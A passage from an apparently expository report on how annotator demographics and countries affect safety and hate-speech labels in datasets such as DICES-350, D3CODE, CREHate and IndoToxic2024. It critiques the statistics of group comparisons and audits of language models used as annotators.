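| Annotators | 123, all in the US | 173, of whom 93 in India and 80 in the US |
| Annotators flagged as unreliable | 19 | 13 |
| Judgements per conversation | 123, or 104 without the flagged annotators | About 73, or 66 without the flagged annotators |
| Who judged what | Everyone judged everything | Each annotator judged a subset |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
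| Recruitment aimed to balance | Race, age and gender | Country and gender |
| Expert safety labels | All conversations | None |

For DICES-350, the team wanted equal numbers of people in twelve groups, combining three age groups (Gen Z, Millennials, and Gen X or older) with four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latine and White). "Latine" is a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina. The annotator pool was fairly even by race and gender but less so by age, with 56 of the 123 annotators in Gen Z. Sixteen people described themselves as multiracial and did not fit any of the twelve groups.

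All annotators in DICES-350 rated the same conversations, so a difference between two groups' ratings cannot be due to one group receiving less safe conversations. In the datasets with five or fewer annotators per text, researchers have to rely on random assignment or statistical adjustment to rule this out.

Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each of the questions, which cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of a content policy. A single "yes" makes the annotator's overall judgement "unsafe", and an "unsure" without any "yes" makes it "unsure". Excluding the flagged annotators, just over 60% of the judgements are "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

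The rule magnifies careless errors. If an annotator has a 1% chance of wrongly ticking "yes" on each of the 16 questions, independently each time, about 15% of safe replies will count as unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 0.149). Two groups' overall judgements could therefore differ because one group worked less carefully.

### Who counts as a bad annotator

Aroyo and colleagues flagged 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the same data, adds unusually frequent disagreement with other annotators as a warning sign. The team checked suspicious cases by hand before excluding anyone, but the disagreement criterion, like the filtering of Measuring Hate Speech, may still exclude people with sincere but unusual opinions.

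Aroyo and colleagues publish the make-up of the pool before and after the removals, so we can work out who was excluded.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 57 |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 47 |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| White | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Gen Z | 56 | 7 | 49 |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 28 |
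| Gen X or older | 31 | 4 | 27 |

The team removed 23% of the men but only 8% of the women. A gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. More men may have rushed through the task or answered in a way that looked like rushing.

The public files include the flagged annotators, and researchers have differed in how many they exclude. Aroyo and colleagues analyse 104 annotators. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) use 112 in *Annotation alignment*, leaving out 11. Two studies from 2026, discussed below, use all 123. The choice can matter with groups this small, because including the flagged annotators adds 14 men to a group of 47. Anyone who reports a group difference in DICES-350 should check whether it holds both with and without the flagged annotators.

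### One reply, judged by 48 people

Homan and colleagues open with one of the 350 conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. Nine of the 25 White annotators (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black annotators (70%).

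To find out how precisely these numbers measure the gap, we can calculate a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share of a group that said "unsafe" and n is the group's size:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With 16 of 23 and 9 of 25, the formula gives a gap of 34 percentage points, plus or minus 27. The true gap could be anywhere from about 7 points, which would hardly matter to a chatbot developer, to about 60, which would mean the two groups judge the reply very differently. The formula also assumes that the annotators were a random sample of Black and White Americans, but they were paid contractors.

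Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it illustrates their point, which makes the gap less surprising. Even if Black and White annotators had identical views, chance would produce a gap this wide in up to seven of 350 conversations. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the conversation mentions lynching. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black annotators more sensitive to the subject.

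However, the other annotators' answers complicate this explanation. Subtracting the Black and White annotators from the totals leaves 56 Asian, Latine and multiracial annotators, 36 of whom (64%) called the reply unsafe. That share is close to the Black annotators' share, so the White annotators are the unusual group.

The example also shows how much a majority label can depend on who is on a small panel. If five people each have a 36% chance of answering "unsafe", like the White annotators, a majority will do so about 25% of the time. If they each have a 70% chance, like the Black annotators, a majority will do so about 83% of the time.

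DICES-350 has enough annotators to detect large differences between groups on a single reply, but not moderate ones. With 25 people in one group and 23 in the other, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance level only if it is at least about 40 percentage points. If they compare the nine White men with the nine Asian women among the 104 annotators, the difference must be roughly 60 points.

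Researchers can find smaller differences by averaging over all 350 conversations, but only up to a point. Some people are stricter than others about everything, and more conversations do not change which people are in the group. The standard error of a group's average is approximately:

√(variance between annotators / number of annotators + variance within annotators / number of judgements)

Suppose the share of replies that each annotator calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across annotators. For a group of 25, the first term alone gives a standard error of 4 points, so a comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 11 points. A researcher who treated the group's 8,750 judgements as independent would calculate a standard error of half a point and could mistake the strictness of a few people for the opinion of a group. Recruiting four times as many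 annotators would halve the true margin of error, while adding 1,000 conversations would barely reduce it.

### Race and gender combined

A difference between groups can also disappear when researchers look at one attribute at a time. If White women are stricter than average and White men more lenient, White annotators as a whole may look typical. Two teams with largely the same members looked for such patterns in DICES.

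Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to 101,286 judgements from both parts of the dataset. In simplified form:

tendency to answer "unsafe" = baseline + annotator's strictness + conversation's riskiness + effects of race, gender, age, education and collection phase + effects of race in combination with each of the others

The model has separate terms for annotators and conversations, so it does not treat one person's hundreds of answers as independent. It also gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is a cautious way to handle small groups.

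Race and gender made a clear difference to safety ratings only in combination. East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to call a reply unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White annotators of either gender. Women reported more risks than men among White and South Asian annotators, but fewer among East Asian annotators.

The result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they live. The model has no term for an annotator's country, and most of the 46 South Asian annotators were presumably recruited in India. If annotators in India apply the questions differently from annotators in the United States, that difference can appear in the model as an effect of race.

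These combinations also add little to the model's fit. With only the annotator and conversation terms, the model accounts for 58.8% of the variation in judgements. Adding demographics and the collection phase raises this to 60.4%, and adding the combinations doesn't change that figure. The term for personal strictness already captured most of the differences between annotators. Demographics may help describe who the strict annotators are, but they do little to improve predictions for people whose strictness the model has estimated.

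Some of the most striking estimates are based on very few people. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous annotators with at most a high-school education were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White annotators to call content unsafe. The dataset has only ten Indigenous annotators across all education levels, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower tendency to call content unsafe to one almost 16 times as high.

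The paper also contradicts itself about age. In the results, older annotators are stricter, with about 35% fewer "safe" ratings for each step up in age group, but the discussion describes younger annotators as stricter. The lynching example is consistent with the results, since 67% of the oldest group and 55% of Gen Z called the reply unsafe, but one conversation isn't enough to establish which account is correct.

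The second team measured whether the members of a group share a view, which is different from whether they are strict. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) compare agreement within a group with agreement between its members and everyone else:

group association index = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside the group

Both measures correct for chance. An index of 1 means knowing someone's group doesn't help predict whom that person agrees with. A higher value suggests that the group shares a view, and a value below 1 means its members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

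| Group in DICES-350 | Members | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.31 |

To test whether an index differed from chance, the GRASP team randomly reassigned the demographic profiles among the 104 annotators many times and recalculated the index each time. They kept each person's 350 answers together because those answers aren't independent of one another. Every group in the table except multiracial women had an index that was significant at the 5% level. But the team tested many groups, and some will pass that threshold by chance. After the team corrected for this, only the index for White men remained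 significant.

So the firmest result concerns nine people, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Multiracial women had the most extreme index, 0.31, but there were only four of them, so it could easily be due to chance.

Which racial groups agree most also depends on the measure. When Prabhakaran and colleagues counted how many members of a group gave the group's most common answer, White annotators agreed the most, at 74% on average. On the chance-corrected measure, the White and Asian groups had the lowest agreement (0.145). People who nearly always answer "safe" will often give the same answer, even if they disagree about which replies are unsafe.

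The GRASP team found no significant effect for age and suggested that balancing a pool by age may matter less for this task. They did not test combinations of age and race because some groups were too small. Only two annotators were White Millennials, for example. The age counts in their paper are also doubtful. It lists 34 annotators in Gen Z and 42 in Gen X or older, while Aroyo and colleagues count 49 and 27. The 55% in the example from Homan and colleagues supports Aroyo's counts, since 27 of 49 people is 55%, but no whole number of people out of 34 rounds to 55%.

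GRASP and the multilevel model both suggest that researchers should look at race and gender together. However, GRASP does not independently confirm the model's findings, because all of its DICES judgements came from the same 104 people who supplied many of the model's. Testing whether Asian women in general judge chatbots differently would require a new and larger pool of annotators.

### Testing models against each group

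Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, so it is important to know whose judgements these models reproduce. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the safety of the 350 conversations and compared its ratings with the annotators' average. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with that average, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator.

They then repeated the comparison for ten groups defined by race and gender. The groups' correlations with GPT-4 did not differ significantly, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out substantial differences. Movva and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are needed to determine whether GPT-4 agrees more closely with some groups than others. In a further test, GPT-4 could not predict which conversations one group would consider less safe than another, so a developer could not use it to find the replies on which groups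 are likely to disagree.

Unequal group sizes can also create an apparent disparity, as may have happened when Binns and colleagues compared men's and women's labels. Suppose the agreement between any two annotators is 0.2, about the level in DICES-350, and GPT-4 matches the underlying views of every group equally well. GPT-4's ratings would then correlate at about 0.54 with the average of the 16 Black women but only 0.48 with the average of the seven Black men. An auditor has to correct for this, or compare samples of equal size, before concluding that a model serves Black men worse.

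A study from November 2026 seems at first to have found the disparity that Movva and colleagues could not establish. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test of whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator. It repeatedly draws three human judgements of each text, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. A small loss is acceptable, up to a tenth of the human disagreement. With R for agreement, the model passes if the following holds in at least 95% of the draws:

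R with the model − R among humans + 0.1 × (1 − R among humans) > 0

On DICES-350, human agreement is 0.20, so the permitted loss is 0.08. Four of the eleven language models tested passed when compared with the whole annotator pool: Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro and its small open model Gemma-3-12B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. The other three failed in the group the paper calls Latinx, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two others.

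The results don't establish Omar and colleagues' claim that this is a misalignment with one group that the pooled test averages out. They used a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the model is unacceptably worse than a human unless there is strong evidence otherwise. A model can fail because it is worse or because the evidence is too weak to show that it is good enough. According to the paper's appendix, every failure was narrow, with the deciding statistic only slightly below zero. The researchers also did not test whether the models did worse with Latine annotators than with others, which matters because almost identical results can produce a narrow pass in one group and a narrow failure in another.

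Even a good model is likely to fail at least one of 13 tests. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each group and the tests are independent, it will pass all 13 only about a quarter of the time. The exact figure will differ because each annotator belongs to several groups, so the tests overlap. Omar and colleagues warn that researchers should account for multiple comparisons before drawing conclusions about individual groups. Three models failing in the same group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were tested against the same 22 people.

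The test is also harder to pass in groups whose members agree with each other. Agreement was highest among Latine annotators (0.25) and lowest among White annotators (0.14). After subtracting the permitted loss, a panel that includes the model needs an agreement of 0.175 in the Latine group but only 0.054 in the White group. Two of the three pairs in such a panel include the model. If the model's agreement with individual annotators is 0.13 in both groups, and it uses each label as often as they do, the panels come out at:

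- Latine group: (0.25 + 0.13 + 0.13) / 3 = 0.17, just below the requirement
- White group: (0.14 + 0.13 + 0.13) / 3 = 0.13, well above it

A model that agrees equally well with members of both groups can therefore fail the test for one group and pass it for the other. The failure could still be informative, because GRASP also found unusually high agreement among Latine annotators, who may share a view that the three models miss. But the test does not show whether the models fit Latine annotators worse or the group's high agreement makes the test harder to pass.

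Low agreement is a problem for the passes too. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Eight of the 13 groups do not reach 0.2, including women, White annotators and Asian annotators. The researchers also included all 123 annotators, 19 of whom had been flagged for poor work. None of the 19 were Latine, while between 17% and 21% of every other racial group had been flagged, which may have lowered the standard in those groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because Latine annotators also had the highest agreement of any racial group in GRASP, which excluded the flagged annotators.

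An annotator-group audit would be more useful if it estimated how much a model's agreement differs between two groups and reported the interval around that difference. With 22 Latine annotators, the interval would probably be wide, but readers could see how large a disparity is consistent with the data.

### What the annotators were judging

All these comparisons assume that the annotators' answers express their views on the chatbot's reply. Two findings raise doubts about this.

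First, the annotators often disagreed with Google's own trust-and-safety experts, who write annotation guidelines and supervise safety tests. One expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts verified the label. This label differed from the annotators' majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened in 4%. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of conversations with safe and unsafe labels. If the experts labelled half of the conversations "unsafe", the majority labelled about 60% of those conversations "safe".

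The Google study *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* examines these disagreements and links them to the structure of a conversation, its content and the reasons people gave for their ratings. It argues against automatically treating the expert label as the truth. Experts know the policy better, but ordinary users may know better what would upset them. Because the experts were stricter than the majority, judging groups against expert labels will tend to make strict groups look more accurate than lenient ones.

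The second doubt is whether all annotators understood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a small rule-based model for each of the 123 annotators. Its rules link features of a conversation, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject, to that person's "unsafe" labels. They then compared each annotator's rules with rules learned the same way from the expert labels.

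Some annotators consistently labelled conversations unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues conclude that these annotators judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. They call this an operational failure, which better instructions could fix. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without contradicting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute these cases to gaps in the policy, which didn't say whether such replies count as safe.

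Annotators who misread the task and also count the user's words against the chatbot will label more conversations unsafe, so this mistake cannot explain why the majority was so much more lenient than the experts. If everyone had judged only the last reply, the gap would probably have been even wider.

But it could create or hide differences between demographic groups. Oesterling and colleagues also trained a model on each group's majority labels and found rules that appeared in one group but not in another. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The researchers present such cases as differences in values and report that a group's unique rules often apply to the conversations on which it disagrees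 with others. But they appear to have checked this on the same 350 conversations used to train the model, so some of the rules may not hold for new conversations.

In the lynching example, it is hard to tell whether annotators disagreed because they held different values or because they understood the task differently. The user wrote the disturbing words, and the chatbot only went along with them. An annotator who called the reply unsafe may have been judging the user's message, or may have thought that a chatbot should not cheerfully agree to such a suggestion. If Black and White annotators differed in how often they took the user's words into account, part of the 34-point gap would reflect how they understood the instructions. Separate ratings of the user's message and the chatbot's reply would help to distinguish these explanations, but the DICES annotators gave safety ratings only once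 per conversation.

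## Datasets that record the annotator's country and culture

Most annotator attributes in safety data follow American survey categories. Kumar et al. and Sachdeva et al. recruited annotators only in the United States, and the DICES team balanced one of its pools across Asian, Black, Latine and White Americans. A company that moderates posts in Lagos, Jakarta and Singapore learns little from these datasets about how its users would judge a text. Three other datasets include annotators outside the United States and record where they live or which local groups they belong to.

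| | D3CODE | CREHate | IndoToxic2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 4,554 English comments | 1,580 English posts | 43,692 Indonesian texts |
| Annotators | 4,309 in 21 countries | 1,061 in five countries | 19 in Indonesia |
| Annotators per text | About 33, with at least three from each of eight regions | 25, five from each country | Not stated, apart from 449 shared training texts |
| Attributes recorded | Country, region, age, gender, socio-economic status, moral values | Country, age, gender, race, education, politics, religion | Ethnicity, religion, disability, gender, age, LGBTQ+ identity, education, work, place of residence, presidential vote |

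### Which countries hate-speech datasets represent

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages. For Twitter data in English, Arabic and Spanish, they inferred the writers' countries from location tags and user profiles. Most of the English writers came from the United States and Britain, most of the Arabic writers from Jordan, and most of the Spanish writers from Chile and Spain. India, Nigeria and Pakistan supplied far fewer of the English tweets than their English-speaking populations would suggest. The exact shares are uncertain because they could locate the writers of only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.

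These figures describe the speaker group. Much less is known about the annotators' countries, and no English dataset of real posts documents both the countries its posts came from and the countries its annotators came from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets document both and show at least some overlap between them. A mismatch can produce wrong labels because a word can be harmless in one country and hateful in another. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain.

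Tonneau and colleagues also report that English is losing its dominance, falling from 100% of the datasets in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of 135 datasets, disagree that its dominance is declining. Part of the fall may come from how Tonneau and colleagues counted, since they included only datasets they could obtain, in eight languages chosen in advance. English accounts for 29 of their 75 datasets, which is also 39%, so the 2023 figure seems to be cumulative, covering all their datasets published up to then. A cumulative share that starts at 100% falls as soon as a dataset in another language is added, and it doesn't show how many of the newest datasets are in English.

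### D3CODE: region, moral values and individual differences

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited at least 450 people from each of eight regions, such as Latin America, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Each person used a five-point scale to rate how offensive they found 35 comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia and Civil Comments data. The team favoured comments likely to divide opinion, mention a social group or involve a moral judgement. Half of the annotators received a definition of extremely offensive language, and half relied on their own.

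On a scale starting at 0, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.19 in the Arab region, with Latin America at 1.13. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and the regional differences remained when the team adjusted for age, gender or socio-economic status. The definition reduced these differences only slightly.

More than 500 people took part in every region, so these averages are fairly precise. The published spreads imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1 points for the difference between two regions. But only about four people per region rated each comment. By country, the average was 1.3 people per comment for the United States and one person for every three comments for South Korea. Researchers can therefore use D3CODE to compare how readily people in different regions call comments offensive, but not to find out what Koreans think of a particular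 comment.

Conclusions about types of country are less secure, because the dataset covers only 21 countries. Davani and colleagues tested whether people take less offence in countries that are culturally closer to the United States. The effect was not significant (p = 0.18), but it became significant (p = 0.005) when they removed China, whose 176 annotators gave unusually low ratings.

After rating the comments, annotators answered 36 questions about their moral values. The answers produced a score from 1 to 5 for each of six concerns, including Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation). Davani and colleagues found that the Care and Purity scores partly explain the differences between regions. They also found that individual differences account for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region.

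The 39.5% covers every stable difference between annotators, including carelessness and a habit of using the top of the scale, and not only differences in moral values. Xu and Jurgens cite the study as evidence that moral values influence judgements of offence more strongly than geographic or cultural background does. The published figures do not establish this, because the study doesn't report how much of the variance moral values alone explain.

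The estimated effects of moral values are modest. An annotator who scores one point above their country's average on Care rates comments 0.14 points more offensive; for Purity, the difference is 0.05 points. The gap between the Arab region and Oceania is 0.39 points. For the model to predict a gap that large between two people from the same country, they would have to differ by almost three points on Care, on a scale that spans four.

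The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than that of an individual's own score (0.27 against 0.14), but it was not significant (p = 0.087), probably because 21 countries are too few to estimate it well. Davani and colleagues nonetheless interpret the non-significant result as a sign that personal values matter more than shared ones.

Other researchers may not be able to check these results with the public files. The repository for *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to the annotator's age, gender, socio-economic status, country and region, but its description of the files lists no moral scores.

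The team also excluded anyone who found any of five test comments offensive. One of these was "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." The researchers all agreed that it was inoffensive, but someone raised with different manners might find it dismissive. A screening question like this can remove some of the cultural variation the study was designed to measure.

### CREHate: the same posts in five countries

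For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023), annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 posts as hate or not. Of these, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection. The team gathered the other 600 from Reddit and YouTube, 150 for each country except the United States, using words that local people had named as hateful. Each country's label for a post is the majority vote of its five annotators.

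The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Much of this disagreement is unrelated to country. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 judgements, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on about 81% of posts. The average pair of countries agreed only two percentage points less often. Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often, a gap that random grouping almost never produced.

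Five people are too few to establish a country's opinion of a post. If 60% of the people in a country consider a post hateful, the majority of a random panel of five will label it "not hate" about 32% of the time. If two countries both have this 60% share, their panels will give the post different labels 43% of the time.

The remaining differences may not all be cultural. The team recruited annotators through Mechanical Turk in the United States, Tictag in Singapore and Prolific elsewhere. About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. Differences between these two countries could therefore partly reflect the annotators' ages or the platforms they use.

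### IndoToxic2024: local categories, few people

Susanto, Wijanarko and colleagues (2024) collected Indonesian posts and articles around the 2024 presidential election for *IndoToxic2024*. They asked for annotator suggestions from representatives of groups targeted by hate in earlier elections, such as Chinese Indonesians, Christians, disabled people and the Shia and Ahmadiyya Muslim minorities. The public release has one file of labels and another of annotator data, with attributes chosen for Indonesia, including religion, ethnicity and the candidate each annotator supported.

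The 19 annotators include three disabled people, three Chinese Indonesians, two people from the Shia and Ahmadiyya communities and one LGBTQ+ person. When a group has only one annotator, its labels reflect only that person's view. There are only 346 Ahmadiyya labels.

Even the comparison between the six men and 13 women is uncertain. Men labelled 19.3% of their texts toxic and women 13.0%. Susanto and colleagues cite a significant chi-squared test as evidence of a gender difference, but the test treats thousands of labels from the same 19 people as independent. If the share of texts labelled toxic has a standard deviation of eight percentage points across people, the 6.3-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points, and two or three strict men could have produced the gap.

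Agreement between annotators also gives little support for a gender divide. On a chance-corrected measure, agreement was 0.61 among women, 0.54 among men, and 0.58 between women and men. Men therefore agreed slightly more with women than with each other, which is the opposite of what the GRASP team would count as a shared view among men.

Differences between religious groups' labels may also reflect differences in the texts they read. In one large batch, about half of each annotator's texts mentioned that person's own group, so Christian and Muslim annotators judged different texts. Susanto and colleagues therefore left religion and ethnicity out of their chi-squared tests, but they did compare classifiers trained on Muslims' labels with classifiers trained on everyone else's. The table shows the F1 scores.

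| Training labels | Tested on non-Muslims' labels | Tested on Muslims' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Muslims' | 0.605 | 0.597 |
| Muslims' | 0.628 | 0.660 |

Susanto and colleagues conclude that a classifier predicts the labels of the group it was trained on better than the other group's labels. This is true of each classifier. But the classifier trained on Muslims' labels also predicted non-Muslims' labels better than the classifier trained on non-Muslims' labels did. A difference in norms cannot explain this, but it could happen if the classifier trained on Muslims' labels had more or better training data.

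Annotators also learned a detailed codebook and repeated their training until they agreed well enough. This made the task largely prescriptive, so any remaining difference between groups is not simply a difference of opinion.

### Why race and class categories do not travel

CREHate records its annotators' race with options such as Asian, Black, Hispanic and White, and lists every annotator in Singapore as Asian. This category does not separate the Chinese majority from the Malay and Indian minorities, although local hate speech is often about these divisions. One post in the dataset complains that Malays act "holier than thou". The Australian and British panels labelled it hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. Only five of the 101 Singaporean annotators said they were Muslim. Since nearly all Malay Singaporeans are Muslim, very few of the annotators can have been Malay, so the Singaporean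 label is probably a poor guide to how the people targeted would judge the post.

The same demographic category can also have different social meanings in different countries. Black people are a minority in the United States and the majority in South Africa. Christians are the largest religious group in the United States but a vulnerable minority in Indonesia. If Christian annotators in both countries flag an insult to Christians, the Indonesians may be reacting to a threat that most American Christians have never faced.

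Pooling the countries makes it hard to separate the effects of race and country. Lee and colleagues report that labels in CREHate differ significantly by race (p = 0.002), but 134 of the 157 Black annotators are South African and 101 of the 183 Asian annotators are Singaporean. An apparent effect of race could therefore largely be an effect of country, and the reverse is also possible. To separate them, researchers would need several ethnic groups within each country, which the Singaporean data lacks.

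Class is also hard to compare across countries. The lowest income bracket that Founta and colleagues report is below €10,000 a year. The average Indonesian wage in 2024 was about 3.5 million rupiah a month, or roughly €2,500 a year, so an Indonesian earning twice the average would still fall in that bracket. Davani and colleagues instead asked people to rate their own socio-economic status. This avoids currency and price differences, but a German and a Ghanaian who give themselves the same rating may have very different incomes, schooling and internet access.

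Researchers can deal with this by recording ethnicity, religion and class in local terms, and comparing groups within a country first. To compare across countries, they could then ask whether each group is a minority in its country or a common target of abuse. Age is easier to compare because it is measured in years everywhere, though being 60 may affect people's judgements differently in Japan and Nigeria.

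### Auditing a system used worldwide

An auditor can compare a moderation system's scores with each country's labels, but a lower correlation for one country does not always mean that the system fits its people worse. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective's scores correlated most strongly with majority judgements from Latin America and the Arab region, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere, the two regions where people took offence least often. A correlation with a yes-or-no label falls as one answer becomes rarer. If Perspective separated offensive from inoffensive comments by one standard deviation everywhere, the correlation would be 0.42 where people call 30% of comments offensive and 0.34 where they call 15% offensive. An auditor should also compare the AUC, which does not depend on how common the offensive label is.

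Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with a 2023 version of GPT-4, which matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. Singaporean annotators also agreed with each other less, so their majority labels were noisier. When the researchers kept only posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. The two countries' sets of posts were no longer identical, but the remaining gap makes it less likely that noise alone explains the difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in Singapore, its accuracy on the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

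The choice of posts matters as much as the choice of annotators. GPT-4 matched South African labels on 80.6% of the mostly American posts, but on only 73.8% of the posts collected in the other four countries. An auditor who used only the first group would have overestimated how well GPT-4 matches South African judgments. D3CODE has this limitation because all of its comments come from Jigsaw's English data. Its Egyptian ratings therefore cannot be used to test how a system handles Arabic. They also leave out Egyptians without fluent English, because annotators had to read and write English well.

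A system can also agree closely with a country's majority while failing to protect its minorities. If most Indonesians accept an insult to Ahmadiyya Muslims, a system that leaves it online will match the country's majority label. Davani and colleagues warn that defining harm by a culture's prevailing values can conflict with fairness to marginalized people within it.

Checking for this requires several groups in every country, which soon takes an impractical number of annotators. To detect a difference between 50% and 70% on one text, 93 annotators per group are enough, but three local groups in each of D3CODE's 21 countries would then require 5,859 people. The same calculation applies to PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies that also covers many countries. For now, an auditor with a limited budget will probably learn more from a few countries with large, locally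 defined groups than from a few dozen people in each of 50 countries.

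## Preference and moderation data used to train language models

Developers use two main kinds of data to train chatbots to be safe. Preference data record which of two or more replies to the same prompt a person picked as better or safer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model (also called a preference model), which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Moderation data are labelled prompts and replies used to train guard models.

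Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial chatbots, so outsiders usually can't find out who judged the replies used to train a particular one. But they can examine the public datasets, which researchers use to train and test many open models.

### What the public files contain

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") in 2022. Its preference files contain pairs of conversations, one "chosen" and one "rejected", but no information about the people who chose between them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they let crowdworkers use their common sense to define helpful and harmless behaviour. This is descriptive annotation, so it matters who the crowdworkers were.

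The same release includes red-team data, conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 such attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Each transcript comes with an anonymous worker number, the platform the worker used and the worker's own rating of the attack's success, from 0 to 4. This is a level 3 release, but each conversation has only that one rating, so researchers can't compare different people's ratings of the same conversation.

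At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The preference model learned from these choices, not from the ratings. The red-team file identifies workers but omits their choices, which are in the preference files, where workers aren't identified.

Anthropic asked about demographics, and 115 of the 324 workers completed the survey. Of those 115, 82% were White, ten were Black and none were under 25. Ganguli and colleagues note that, because the survey was anonymous, even they could not examine how demographics affected the attacks.

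For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers judge chatbot answers against 14 categories of harm. The larger version has 333,963 judgements of 99,734 question-answer pairs, or about 3.3 per pair. The public file gives each judgement its own row but no annotator identifier, which puts it at level 2. All the crowdworkers had at least a college-level education. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotation team had limited demographic diversity and similar cultural backgrounds.

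*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents WildGuardMix, which has 86,759 training items, most of them written and labelled with the help of language models. Three human annotators labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-reply pairs in the test set, and a majority vote decided the label. The annotators had to speak English, have an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks and agree with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. Munir and colleagues argue that high agreement scores reward teams for removing annotators who diverge, and this screening removes such people before labelling starts.

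Two other datasets are common in guard-model research. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had people label about 11,000 prompts and conversations for NVIDIA's Aegis. The public file lists several annotators' labels for a text side by side, but includes no annotator attributes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built ToxicChat from about 10,000 prompts that users had typed into an online chatbot demo. Four researchers labelled some of the prompts, and automatic tools cleared others as harmless. A column in the file shows which rows a person labelled.

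| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | What users learn about annotators | Closest release level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, preference pairs | Crowdworkers | Nothing in the files | 1 |
| HH-RLHF, red-team transcripts | The worker who carried out the attack | Anonymous number and platform; survey summary for 115 of 324 workers | 3, with one annotator per text |
| BeaverTails | Over 70 crowdworkers | Minimum education and English proficiency | 2 |
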